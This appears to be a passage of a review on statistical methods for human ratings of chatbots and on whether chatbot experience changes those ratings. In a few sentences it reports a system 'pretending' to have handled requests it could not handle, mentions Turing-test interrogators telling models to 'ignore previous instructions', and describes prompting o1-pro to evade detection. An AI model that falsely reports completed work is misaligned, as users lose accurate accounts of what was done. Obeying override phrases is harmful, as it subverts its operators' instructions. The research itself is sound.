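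Researchers who don't want to fit a multilevel model can average each rater's scores and compare the groups' averages, for example ten raters' averages with ten others'. This gives nearly the same answer as the model when everyone rates the same items. They can also use a bootstrap, in which a computer draws raters at random from the original pool, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result thousands of times. Each draw should include all of a rater's ratings.

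In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how much keeping track of who gave each rating matters when comparing two AI models. They simulated one model whose answers came from the same pool as the human raters' and another with 30% of its answers scrambled, then checked whether a test could tell them apart. With 5,000 ratings from the DICES safety data, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference) was 0.019 when they drew raters afresh for each conversation and 0.045 when they kept each rater's judgements together. In a larger set of social-media comments, which raters had judged in batches of 20, keeping track of the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result on the same measure from 500 to 2,500.

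Steen and Markert had found a similar problem in studies that compare summarisation systems. They generated artificial ratings in which no system was better than any other but raters and documents still varied. Standard tests should report a significant difference in 5% of such datasets. In the worst designs, they reported these false differences up to eight times as often, and the error rate rose as the number of raters fell. Steen and Markert also reviewed 58 papers on new summarisation systems from 2017 to 2019 that included human evaluations, and found none that used a multilevel model.

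### POPQUORN with and without a rater term

The same issue changed the conclusions from the POPQUORN data, in which 262 people gave Reddit comments 13,036 ratings for offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. Pei and Jurgens predicted the ratings from gender, ethnicity, age and education, using a regression with a random intercept for each comment but none for each rater. In this model, Black raters scored the same comments 0.18 points higher than Asian raters, people aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than the youngest group, and non-binary raters scored them lower than men, all with p-values below 0.001. Scores did not differ significantly between men and women or between education levels.

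Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed the same ratings with random intercepts for both comments and raters. They found no main effect of any background variable, meaning that no group reliably gave higher or lower scores overall. But besides changing the rater term, they added 113 features of the text, such as the number of hateful words, and the interactions between these features and the raters' backgrounds, which brought the model to 455 effects. Because there were so many, they used a horseshoe prior, which assumes that most effects are close to zero. It pulls small or uncertain estimates towards zero and leaves large, well-supported ones mostly unchanged. They kept only effects whose 90% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 90% probability according to the model, excluded zero.

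Either change could have removed the demographic effects. A prior that shrinks uncertain estimates might remove a real but modest difference between groups. In an appendix, Maurer and colleagues separate the two explanations by rerunning the original analysis as an ordinary regression, without shrinkage or text features. They first include an intercept for comments only, then intercepts for both comments and raters. The table shows six of the 16 background comparisons.

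| Comparison | Difference, comments only | Standard error | p | Difference, comments and raters | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian raters | +0.18 | 0.04 | <0.001 | +0.19 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Hispanic and Asian raters | −0.41 | 0.08 | <0.001 | −0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Non-binary raters and men | −0.23 | 0.06 | <0.001 | −0.23 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Women and men | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
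| Ages 25–29 and over 65 | −0.30 | 0.04 | <0.001 | −0.30 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Ages 60–64 and over 65 | +0.20 | 0.05 | <0.001 | +0.19 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

Of the 16 comparisons, 14 were significant when the model included an intercept for comments only, and none were once it also included an intercept for raters. Adding the rater intercept therefore removes every significant effect, even without the horseshoe prior.

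The estimated differences barely changed, but their standard errors grew about 3.6 times, so the pattern in the real data matches the worked example. With 50 ratings per person, standard errors grow by that much if stable differences between raters account for about a quarter of the variation left after adjusting for the comments.

Pei and Jurgens's analysis treated evidence from 262 people as if it came from 13,036, but the reanalysis does not rule out an effect of background on these ratings. The best estimate of the gap between Black and Asian raters is still about 0.19 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from about −0.13 to +0.50, so the true gap could be zero or half a point. Three age bands between 25 and 39 also come close to differing significantly from the over-65s, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.08. These results are not independent because they share a comparison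 group, but a single test for a trend across all ages might be more sensitive than nine comparisons with the oldest group.

Two interactions between rater background and text remained in the larger model. Hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters', and men and women responded differently to comments that named people. These resemble rater-by-system interactions, with comments in place of systems, because they affect which comments a group considers worst, not just how high its scores are overall.

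### Testing whether groups rank systems differently

To test for an interaction, researchers have to compare the gap between the bots' ratings in one group with the gap in the other. A significant preference for bot Y in one group but not in the other doesn't show that the groups disagree. Suppose one group puts Y ahead by 0.40 points and the other by 0.25, each with a standard error of 0.18. The first lead is significant (2.2 times its standard error) and the second is not (1.4 times). But the difference between the leads is only 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.25, so these results give almost no reason to think that the groups differ.

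The test also needs the random slope. A random intercept accounts for people who score everything high, but not for people who have their own preference between the bots, and a few such people in one group can look like a preference of the whole group. Suppose each person in the two groups of ten rates 25 replies from each bot, personal preferences between the bots vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the groups' gaps between the bots differ by 0.3. The standard error of that interaction is about 0.1 without the random slope and about 0.25 with it, so the ratio of the interaction to its standard error falls from nearly 3 to 1.2.

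In *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, Barr (2013) simulated 10,000 datasets for each design. In each dataset, 24 people in two groups responded several times under two conditions, and Barr tested whether the effect of the condition differed between groups. Models with a random intercept for each person but no random slope for condition falsely detected an interaction in 17% of datasets when each person responded four times per condition, 27% with eight responses, and 40% with sixteen. Models that included the slope stayed at about 6%. Without the slope, more responses per person raised the error rate because the estimated uncertainty shrank, even though the difference between groups still depended on which people were sampled.

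Social scientists have had the same problem with surveys that cover many countries. Heisig and Schaeffer (2019), in *Why You Should Always Include a Random Slope*, argue that leaving out the random slope usually makes results look much more certain than they are. They looked at test statistics from sociology and suggest that many reported interactions would not be significant in a correct model.

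This casts some doubt on the two interactions in POPQUORN. Maurer and colleagues did not include random slopes because the computation was not feasible with hundreds of predictors. Some raters may react more strongly to hateful words than others, and if several of these raters happened to be among the older ones in this sample, their reactions could appear in the model as an effect of age. The horseshoe prior offers some protection against weak results, but it does not replace the missing random slopes.

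Some effects survive the stricter test. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026), a study of how AI systems rate faces, used AI ratings to predict individual people's ratings of the same faces. Its model included random intercepts for raters and faces, and a random slope that let each rater follow the AI more or less closely. Men's ratings still followed the AI's less closely than women's did, for all four AI systems and for their pooled ratings. The effect was small, and the raters were mostly young and female, but a few unusual men are unlikely to explain the result because the model already gave each rater their own slope.

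Statistical models that account for differences between raters only with an intercept remain common. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that adapt to individual users, each participant rated four AI models once in each of four domains, for a total of 16 ratings. The main statistical model for those ratings has an intercept for each participant but no term for a participant's consistent preference among the AI models. Omitting that term doesn't change the estimates of the AI models' average scores, but it can overstate how certain the differences between them are.

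When each person gives few ratings, adding slopes often prevents the software from finding a stable estimate, and researchers disagree about how many to include. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of how people understand foreign accents, describes two approaches. Some researchers add every slope the design allows, while others add only those that improve the model's fit, because they think extra slopes can hide real effects. Barr's simulations suggest that including the slope for the interaction under test hides few real effects. With four responses per condition, models without that slope detected real interactions 70% of the time, compared with 51% for models with it, but nearly all of the difference arose because the models without it produced too many false positives. After he adjusted for this, the figures were 50% and 47%.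 If a model is too complicated to fit, he advises keeping the slope for the interaction under test and dropping something else.

### How many raters a comparison needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. In the worked example, detecting a leniency gap of 0.3 with 80% power takes about 65 raters in each group if everyone scores 50 replies, or about 85 if everyone scores five. The total number of ratings falls from 6,500 to 850, so a limited budget is better spent on more raters who each score fewer replies.

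Interactions can be easier or harder to detect than leniency. Comparing a person's scores for two bots removes that person's general harshness, so about 53 raters per group would be enough to detect an interaction of 0.3 in the example. But the difference between groups' preferences will often be smaller than the gap between the systems. Halving the interaction to 0.15 quadruples the number of raters needed to about 210 per group.

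Few studies of AI systems come near these numbers. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long AI-written texts. Among the papers that gave the number of raters, the median was three. None of the 284 used a power calculation to choose its sample size, and only 9% reported any statistical measure such as a significance test. A study with three raters can't compare groups, because at least one group would have only one person.

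Designs of this size can be too small even for the simpler task of comparing systems. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reports simulations of the most common design at EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language technology. In that design, three workers each rated 100 items. When ratings varied as much as in most of the datasets the researchers examined, the design was underpowered unless the two systems differed by at least a fifth of the scale's range, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

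The best design for ranking systems may be a poor one for comparing raters. Steen and Markert found that, for a fixed budget, collecting one judgement each on many summaries ranked systems more reliably than collecting several judgements each on fewer summaries. A researcher who wants to compare groups of raters has good reason to collect several judgements on each item instead, so that both groups rate the same items. Otherwise, differences between items are mixed up with differences between groups.

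Even large studies can contain small groups. Homan and colleagues had 252 raters, but only ten described themselves as Indigenous, and only seven were in a category called "Other". Of those seven, four were Middle Eastern or North African and had been merged into the category to protect their anonymity, two had declined to state their ethnicity, and one had chosen "other". The model estimated that this group's odds of giving an answer other than "safe" were 2.6 times those of White raters, with a 96% probability that the group's odds were in fact higher and an 89% probability that the difference was large. The model accounted for differences between individual raters, but seven such different people can't easily be taken to represent any population, so the result is little evidence about any ethnic group.

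Partial pooling makes extreme estimates for small groups less likely, which reduces the risk of reading too much into them. It pulls each group's estimate towards the average for all groups, most strongly where there are few raters or their answers vary a lot. It can also make a small group with truly unusual views look more typical than it is, so researchers should report group sizes alongside the estimates.

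### Many variables, many tests

Background questionnaires produce many variables, and each one adds another chance of a false positive. A researcher who tests five background variables against four ratings runs 20 tests. If none of the variables has an effect and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will be significant at the 5% level. With 455 effects, as in the POPQUORN reanalysis, about 23 would be significant by chance in an ordinary regression.

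The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0025. This keeps false positives rare but makes real effects harder to detect. Researchers can instead begin with an omnibus test, a single test of whether there is any difference among several averages. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends this for comparing many AI models on the same set of questions, using one multilevel model instead of a separate test for every pair. Similarly, a researcher with four age bands and five chatbots can first test all the age-by-chatbot terms together, and look for the source of the difference only if the result is significant.

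Repeating the analysis on new raters is more convincing than any correction. Maurer and colleagues came close to this using D3CODE, a dataset in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated the offensiveness of online comments. They randomly split the raters into two halves with similar backgrounds and fitted the same model to each. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves, even though the comments and instructions were identical. A researcher with only one half could not have told which effects would reappear.

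Chatbot use measured on a scale from "never" to "daily" can be split into users and non-users, weekly users and everyone else, or daily users and everyone else. Someone who tries all three splits and reports only the clearest result has run three tests, which raises the chance of a false positive even though only one test appears in the paper. Researchers can guard against this by preregistering the study, which means publishing the analysis plan before they see the data. For a comparison of raters, the plan should state how they will form the groups, which systems and ratings they will compare, whom they will exclude, which random effects the model will contain, and how large a difference would matter. Analyses outside the plan can still provide ideas for the next study, and Maurer and colleagues describe theirs as exploratory.

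A good plan also specifies what to do if the model fails. *The pleasure of effort*, a study of physical responses to mental challenges, preregistered a test of whether the effect of difficulty differed between two groups. The model included a random slope for difficulty, which was to be dropped if the model failed, as it often did. To check that the simpler model did not produce too many false positives, the researchers replaced the responses with random numbers 5,000 times and found a false positive rate close to the expected 5%. However, random numbers contain no stable differences in how individuals react to difficulty, so the check could not reveal the kind of inflation that Barr found. A better simulation would have given each simulated person their own reaction to difficulty.

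### Background variables that go together

Older raters may use chatbots less, and people with more education may use them more. If older raters prefer one system, the reason could be their age, their inexperience with chatbots or both. Including both variables in the model partly separates their effects, because this allows a comparison of older and younger people who use chatbots equally often. But the comparison depends on people who break the pattern, such as older daily users, and there may be few of them. If two variables have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of each estimated effect is about 1.7 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, and a study would need nearly three times as many raters to make up for that.

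Adding variables to a model can also change the question it answers. Suppose that older people use chatbots less because of their age, and that this inexperience makes them prefer the simpler of two systems. A model that holds chatbot use constant will find little effect of age, which is correct for people with equal experience. A company that wants to know whether its older customers will prefer the simpler system needs an estimate that does not hold chatbot use constant.

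Raters' backgrounds can also be correlated with the items they rate. In another dataset, on hate speech, Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu raters seemed to respond differently to comments full of slang, misspellings and foreign characters. These comments happened to have more Hindu raters, who tended to label them as not hateful, so the researchers treat the effect as an artefact of who received which comments. Random assignment, or giving every rater the same items, prevents this.

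Homan and colleagues faced a larger version of the problem. The biggest differences in their model were between phases of data collection, but the third phase had both new conversations and new raters. Those raters were all from the United States, while the earlier phases had raters from the United States and India. No statistical adjustment can fully separate influences that changed at the same time. Petrova and colleagues had an easier task because their participants combined ages, ethnicities and political views in many ways, so their model could estimate adjustments for all three together.

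### When a test finds no difference

A non-significant result does not show that two groups rate alike. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) points out that it can mean either that there is no difference large enough to matter or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect one. For example, with three raters per group, almost any comparison will be non-significant.

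To support a claim that groups agree, researchers can use an equivalence test. They first choose the smallest difference that would matter in practice. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends doing this before collecting the data. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the groups. If the whole interval lies within the chosen limit in both directions, they can rule out a larger difference.

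POPQUORN shows how two non-significant results can mean different things. Suppose a researcher had decided in advance that a gap of less than 0.2 points on the five-point scale was too small to matter. With the rater term included, the 90% interval for the gap between women and men runs from about −0.13 to +0.10, so the two groups count as equivalent. For Black and Asian raters, it runs from about −0.08 to +0.45. That result is inconclusive, so it would be wrong to report it as "no effect of ethnicity."

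Bayesian models allow a similar check. Homan and colleagues treated effects of 0.05 or less, in the units of their model, as negligible, and reported the probability that each effect was larger. Their limit is strict, and researchers with a few dozen raters per group will rarely be able to show that a difference is that small.

When the aim is to rank systems, the main concern is an interaction large enough to reverse the ranking in one group. If bot Y leads bot X by an average of 0.5 points across two groups of equal weight, one group can prefer X only if Y's lead differs between the groups by more than 1.0 points. A study that rules out an interaction of that size has good evidence that both groups prefer Y, even if it cannot show that they prefer it by the same amount. If Y leads by only 0.05 points, an interaction of just over 0.1 points is enough to reverse the order in one group, and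 ruling that out would take thousands of raters.

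## Do people with more chatbot experience judge chatbots differently?

There is only thin evidence that experience with chatbots changes how people judge them. People who use chatbots every day might be harder to impress than newcomers, quicker to notice mistakes, or so used to a chatbot's style that they no longer notice it. In two studies of chatbot quality, experienced raters gave different scores from other raters, but both results are based on a handful of people. In a series of Turing tests, how often people used chatbots did not predict whether they could tell a machine from a person. Yet a few people who often used AI for writing could identify AI-written articles almost without error. "Experience" meant something different in each study, which explains part of the disagreement.

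### Experienced raters and a reference score

Santhanam and colleagues studied anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. They trained three chatbots on Reddit conversations and had 77 crowdworkers each score 50 sets of replies for readability and coherence. Some workers also saw a reference reply with a fixed value of 100. Some gave both scores on one screen and others on separate screens. Before starting, 25 of the 77 said they had talked to a chatbot in an earlier study.

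On one screen, these experienced workers averaged 80.4 with the reference and 48.0 without it, a difference of 32 points. All workers in this layout averaged 72.9 and 58.9, so those without experience must have averaged about 70.7 and 63.1, a difference of less than 8 points. On these figures, people who had talked to chatbots in studies relied much more on the reference.

Santhanam and colleagues report the opposite pattern for the separate screens, but some of their figures may be under the wrong heading. The averages they give for inexperienced workers in that layout, 70.74 and 63.12, match to within rounding the averages that inexperienced workers must have had in the one-screen layout. The workers also said whether they had evaluated conversations in earlier studies. When workers are grouped by that answer, the separate-screen figures imply that the reference raised scores by about 8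 points among inexperienced workers and 6 among experienced ones. Read cautiously, the results suggest that the large difference between the groups disappeared on separate screens, but the evidence that it reversed is weak.

The one-screen result is fragile too, because it compares five experienced people who saw the reference with five who did not. Workers could write any number, and without the reference nothing on the screen suggested a scale. If four people averaged 58.5 and a fifth, marking out of ten, averaged 6, the group's average would be 48. The reported significance test compares only the two experienced groups, so it does not test the claim of interest, that the reference affected experienced workers more than inexperienced ones.

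Experience had no consistent effect on agreement between raters either. Santhanam and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when they do not agree at all. When workers rated readability on separate screens without the reference, the correlation was 0.85 among those who had talked to a chatbot in a study and 0.58 among the others. With the reference, it was 0.91 among workers without that experience, while the seven experienced workers showed no detectable agreement.

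Santhanam and colleagues describe their study as exploratory, and it is best treated as a reason for further research. When they compared workers by experience, they also averaged each worker's scores over all three chatbots, so the comparison cannot show whether experienced and inexperienced workers preferred different chatbots.

### Developers as judges

Finch and colleagues compared chatbot developers with crowdworkers and two groups of students, one of which had taken part in the conversations it rated. All four groups judged the same four bots on eight qualities, such as grammar and relevance, by rating single conversations and by comparing pairs of them. The developers came from a university chatbot project and had not worked on any of the four bots.

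The developers saw the bots as further apart than the other groups did. Finch and colleagues measured the gaps between bots in standard deviations. The developers' average gap was 1.10 for grammar, compared with 0.43 to 0.58 in the other groups, and 0.73 for how informative the replies were, compared with 0.19 to 0.27. Their gap for overall quality was only slightly larger, at 0.43 compared with 0.36 to 0.39. Developers had the largest average gap on seven of the eight rating scales and on all eight pairwise questions.

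But there were only three developers, compared with 46 students who talked to the bots, eight who only read the conversations, and 32 crowdworkers. The developers rated 177 of the 400 conversations and judged 72 of the 200 pairs. Such small samples inflate the average gap. If the bots had been identical and the developers had rated about 44 conversations from each, chance alone would have produced an average gap of about 0.17. With 100 conversations from each, it would have produced a gap of 0.11. This difference of about 0.06 is too small to explain the results for grammar or informativeness, but it could explain the result for overall quality.

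Finch and colleagues suggest that the developers gave more extreme ratings when they disagreed with other groups. The developers may also have been more consistent. Less scattered ratings of each bot would make a gap larger in standard deviations, even if it stayed the same in points. On overall quality, agreement was 0.61 between developers and 0.29 between crowdworkers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But consistency cannot explain the result for grammar, where the developers saw the largest gaps and agreed with each other least (0.16). With only three developers, one person's strong views on grammar could have greatly affected the result.

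On seven of the eight rating scales, the pair of groups that agreed most closely about individual conversations included the developers, so the developers' opinions were not unusual. They may have noticed much the same strengths and weaknesses as everyone else but given them more weight. The average gaps don't show whether the developers would have ranked the bots differently, because the gaps don't take into account which bot scored higher.

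Finch and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons of this kind, which gave mixed results. Ram and colleagues (2018) compared ratings from users of 15 chatbots in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition with ratings from Amazon employees. The two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.93, so both groups ranked the bots in nearly the same order. Venkatesh and colleagues (2018) reported low agreement between employees and users on individual conversations but gave no figures. Both results can be true, because disagreements about single conversations tend to cancel out when researchers average ratings from many conversations.

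Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to find out what ordinary people would think of a bot. That is sensible, but their data provide little evidence about frequent users. Developers differ from other people in training and professional interest, and these three also worked on the same project.

### Familiar users ask for different things

Experience can also change the conversation being judged. A person who knows what a booking assistant can do will ask for a table for five on Monday, while a newcomer may ask for somewhere gluten-free that allows dogs. *Revealing User Familiarity Bias in Task-Oriented Dialogue via Interactive Evaluation* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this matters for task-oriented systems, which are chatbots built for jobs such as booking a hotel. Developers usually train and test these systems on conversations in which people follow instructions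 matched to what the system can do.

Kim and colleagues had 20 people each hold about five conversations with a system called GALAXY. Ten followed the usual instructions. The other ten had some of the same goals plus up to two requests that the system could not handle, to imitate people who did not know its limits. Everyone then reported whether they had finished the conversation and whether anything had gone wrong.

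Twenty-four of the 50 conversations with ordinary goals ended without a problem, compared with four of the 49 with unsupported requests. On a scale from 0 (no problem) to 2 (the person gave up), the estimated averages were 0.68 for ordinary goals and 1.39 for unsupported requests, after allowing for differences between participants. In the most striking failure, which Kim and colleagues call "pretending", the system replied as though it had dealt with a request it could not handle. This happened in 23.6% of turns in the conversations with unsupported requests and 2.4% in the others.

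These results are not direct evidence about experienced and inexperienced raters. All 20 participants worked at a technology company and had used AI chatbots before, and Kim and colleagues created the difference in familiarity through their instructions. They also decided how many impossible requests people would make, so the size of the effect depends partly on that choice. But the study shows how interactive raters with identical standards could judge the same system differently, because newcomers will see more failures if they make more requests that it cannot handle.

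### Chatbot use in the Turing tests

Turing tests measure a rater's skill more directly than quality ratings do. Jones and Bergen (2023) ran one on a public website for *Does GPT-4 Pass the Turing Test?*, in which volunteers from social media talked to either a person or a machine for up to five minutes. They expected people who often used chatbots, or knew how language models work, to be better at telling the two apart.

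In the first version of the paper, which analysed 1,405 games, neither factor predicted accuracy. In a later version with 4,730 games, people who knew more about language models were more accurate, and so were those who had played more games. How often people used chatbots still made no detectable difference.

Jones and Bergen (2024) repeated the experiment in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, with 500 Prolific workers who each took part in one game. This time they preregistered the prediction that knowledge would help, but it did not. Their 2025 study again found no effect of knowledge or frequency of use among either the 126 students or the 158 Prolific workers.

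| Turing test | Games | Knowledge of language models | Frequency of chatbot use | Number of games played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first version | 1,405 | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| 2023, later version | 4,730 | More knowledge, higher accuracy | No significant effect | More games, higher accuracy |
| 2024, Prolific | About 400 | No significant effect | No significant effect | One game each |
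| 2025, students | 445 | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| 2025, Prolific | 576 | No significant effect | No significant effect | More games, higher accuracy |

The result for frequency of chatbot use is the most consistent in the table, but it does not rule out an effect. If half of the roughly 400 interrogators in 2024 used chatbots often and half did not, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy gap of about 14 percentage points, and it could easily have missed a smaller one. Still, the tests make it unlikely that using a chatbot every day turns most people into good detectors.

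The evidence on knowledge is weaker, because knowledge predicted accuracy in the largest dataset but not when Jones and Bergen tested the same idea on new people. The effect may be real but too small for any but the largest study to detect. Knowledge may also have been correlated with something else among the volunteers, who were probably mostly men in their twenties and thirties with postgraduate education and an interest in language models. In addition, people rated their own knowledge, and someone who has read a lot about language models may never have tried to identify one in conversation.

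Other results from 2025 appeared in only one of the two samples. For example, Prolific workers who thought AI was more intelligent were less accurate, but this pattern did not appear among students. Students who thought they had done well had done better, while Prolific workers' estimates of their performance were unrelated to their results. Testing about nine variables in two samples would produce roughly one significant result by chance, and no variable predicted accuracy in both.

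### When familiarity misleads

Jones and Bergen prompted the language models in these tests to use slang, keep their messages short and make spelling mistakes, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit of chatbot experience. In 2023 they pointed out that people who knew ChatGPT well would expect long, polite and grammatical replies, and might be especially surprised not to see them.

Accurate knowledge of current chatbots can lead people to the wrong answer. ELIZA is a simple program from the 1960s that turns a person's own words into questions. In the first version of the 2023 study, interrogators judged it to be human in 27% of games, compared with 14% for the best version of GPT-3.5. Some said that ELIZA was too bad to be a modern AI and so was probably an uncooperative person.

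Some machines also fooled so many people that experienced interrogators had little room to outscore inexperienced ones. In 2025, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games when it had instructions to play a young, introverted character.

Specific knowledge may still have helped. Interrogators in 2025 were most accurate when they said something strange to see the reaction, or used a well-known trick such as telling the machine to ignore its previous instructions. However, few people tried either, and people who were already good interrogators may have been more likely to use these tactics. Asking people how often they use chatbots also doesn't measure whether they know tactics that work.

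### Detecting AI-written articles

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) report a much stronger result in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They gave readers 300 non-fiction articles in five batches of 60. Human journalists wrote half of the articles, and language models given the same titles and subtitles wrote the rest. For each article, readers decided whether a person or an AI had written it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, marked revealing passages and explained their decision in a paragraph.

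Five people who often used AI for writing read all 300 articles. Their majority vote was wrong on only one. Four others, who had either not used AI or not used it for writing, read the first batch and did about as well as chance. They recognised 57% of the AI articles but also labelled 52% of the human ones as AI. Even so, their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5, not far below the frequent users' 4.39.

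The majority vote of the five frequent users was more accurate than any one of them. Individually, they were right about 91% of the time across the 300 articles, with overall accuracy ranging from 79% to 96%. Individual verdicts on the first batch allow a fairer comparison with the other group, and there the five were right 94% of the time and the four others 53%. If frequent chatbot use had produced a gap anywhere near that size in the Turing tests, even the smaller ones would very likely have detected it.

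The successful readers' explanations suggest what they had learned. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of them, pointing to words that language models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial." They also noticed repeated sentence patterns, quotations that all sounded alike, and vaguely optimistic endings. The other readers suspected any fancy word or neutral tone, and expected people to make fewer grammatical errors than AI, when the opposite was true.

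### Why the findings on detection differ

The most likely explanation is that what people did with AI mattered more than how often they used it. One of the four unsuccessful readers used AI every day, but for work in finance and operations rather than for writing. Three of the five successful readers used it only weekly. Measuring experience by frequency alone would have ranked the finance worker above those three.

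Professional experience with language was not enough either. The other three unsuccessful readers were a writer, a tutor who was also a copywriter and author, and someone who did transcription and editing. They had used AI a few times at most. The successful readers had both professional experience with language and regular practice using AI for writing, and most were editors, proofreaders or writers. Spending hours correcting a model's prose teaches a person its habits in a way that asking it for recipes does not. However, this comparison involves nine people, who differed in many other ways.

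Russell and colleagues also selected the five for their ability, so their results show what the best readers can do, not how frequent users perform in general. One person stood out in the pilot, a daily user who edited AI-generated text. The researchers then recruited ten more people who often used AI, had edited its output and had a professional background in writing or editing. These ten took a test of five difficult articles, and only those who got at least four right went on to the full batch. Five people did, and four of them reached the required 90%, joining the daily user from the pilot to make up the final five.

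Only four of the ten people with the right background qualified. Some of the other six may have been good detectors who had bad luck, since a person with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would fail a five-question test about a quarter of the time. But nobody could have passed the full batch by guessing, because the pass mark was 54 out of 60. This suggests that using AI for writing makes a person much more likely to be a good detector, but does not guarantee it.

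The type of text probably matters more than whether people read or converse. Readers can study the words without having to think of the next question, but the students in Rathi and colleagues' study also only read, and they judged the most convincing version of GPT-4 to be human more often than they did real people. The articles averaged between about 600 and 800 words, all in the polished style that language models produce by default, while a game in the 2023 Turing test averaged 320 words, including the interrogator's. Readers spent between five and eight minutes on each article, so they did not have much more time than the interrogators.

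In the last batch, Russell and colleagues tested disguise by giving OpenAI's o1-pro model a guide to the clues that the five readers had described and telling it to avoid them. Four of the five still recognised between 87% and 100% of the AI articles, but the fifth recognised none. Disguise can therefore completely fool some experienced people, although it did not fool the group. An equally careful disguise might work better in short, casual messages, which contain fewer clues.

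Practice at the task explains less. The successful readers received no training and never learned which articles they had misjudged, yet their majority vote was already perfect on the first batch. In the Turing tests, the number of games played predicted accuracy in some samples but not others. Where it did, people may have improved with practice, or those who were good at the game may have chosen to play more often. On the public website, anyone could stop after one game, and about half of the participants in the first version did.

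### From detecting AI to judging its quality

Readers who can spot AI writing may not rate chatbots differently. A reader who knows that language models often use "testament" may find the word irritating, or may not care as long as the answer is useful. One of the successful readers responded to a formulaic ending with "Hello, AI," which suggests some weariness with the style. A heavy user might well mark down a reply that a newcomer finds elegant, but this is untested because Russell and colleagues did not ask their readers how good the articles were.

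Regular use does not seem to make people good at noticing factual mistakes. Warren and colleagues surveyed 5,151 Americans who used AI at least monthly, showing each a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Half of the answers in the study were wrong, some badly. One advised watering a snake plant every day, and another multiplied force by mass to find an acceleration. On a scale from 1 to 5, accuracy ratings averaged 3.78 for correct answers and 3.63 for incorrect ones.

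A gap of 0.15 points is small for people who use chatbots regularly. In a separate survey by Warren and colleagues, 81% of monthly users said they had received at least some inaccurate answers in the past 30 days. Evidently, people who know that chatbots make mistakes do not always recognise one. Spotting a wrong dose of a blood-pressure drug also takes medical knowledge, which using a chatbot does not necessarily provide.

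The experiment left out people who never use AI, who may have been more or less trusting than those who took part. Large studies open to everyone, such as the one by Petrova and colleagues, do not always compare people by chatbot use.

Researchers could test this directly by showing the same replies from several chatbots to people with different histories of chatbot use, including some who have never used one. They could estimate whether experienced people rate replies more harshly overall and, separately, whether they prefer a different chatbot. The researchers would also need to record what people use chatbots for, since the results of Russell and colleagues suggest that a writer and an accountant who both use AI daily may notice very different things.

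Even that test could not show that experience causes the difference. People decide for themselves whether to use chatbots, and those who like a chatbot's style are more likely to keep using one. Daily users might therefore give higher ratings even if experience had not changed their taste. To separate the two explanations, researchers could randomly assign some newcomers to use a chatbot for several weeks and others to wait, then compare the two groups' ratings before the second group starts.

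### What counts as experience keeps changing

The meaning of a questionnaire answer about chatbot experience changes as chatbots spread. When Santhanam and colleagues surveyed crowdworkers in 2020, about a third had talked to a chatbot in a study, and chatbots then often gave dull or incoherent replies. At the end of 2023, only 7% of users in the PRISM survey, at most about a hundred of its 1,500 participants, reported using a language model every day. These daily users were early enthusiasts, so a difference between them and everyone else could reflect an interest in technology as much as time spent with chatbots.

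By May 2025, regular use of AI systems was common. To find 1,000 Americans who used at least one of nine popular systems every month, Warren and colleagues turned away 1,586 people who used them less often or not at all. They lost another 717 for other reasons, such as failing quality checks or belonging to a group that was already full. Assuming those 717 were also monthly users, 52% of the people who answered the question about AI use were. The online panel misses people who are rarely online. The figure also cannot be compared directly with PRISM's, because the two surveys covered different populations and asked about different levels of use.

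As regular use becomes common, it also becomes more varied. In Warren and colleagues' survey, half of the people had used AI for research or recommendations in the past 30 days, and 39% had used it for writing or editing. Only 9% had used it for coding, and 9% for role-playing or games. So about six in ten of these regular users had not recently used AI for writing or editing, which seems to have helped Russell and colleagues' best readers. In such a sample, frequency of use is a poor guide to whether someone knows the typical features of AI prose.

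The group of non-users has also changed. Someone who had never used a chatbot was typical in 2020, but today such a person is more likely to have decided against it, to distrust AI or to have difficulty getting online. Comparing daily users with non-users therefore increasingly mixes the effects of experience with those of attitudes and circumstances. Asking non-users why they don't use chatbots would help separate these effects, but a frequency scale records every non-user as "never".

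Experience with chatbots can go out of date because the chatbots change. One of Russell and colleagues' five readers recognised between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, which came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same reader recognised only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer model that used more contractions and informal language, because this reader took informality as a sign of a human author. Another reader, who had never used Claude, did worse on its articles, but three others who were new to Claude did not.

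For these reasons, an effect of daily chatbot use found in 2023 data may not hold in 2026 data, even if both questionnaires have the same wording. Researchers combining or comparing such datasets need to know when people answered, which systems they had used and what they had used them for.

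## Do education, language fluency and knowledge of the subject change ratings?

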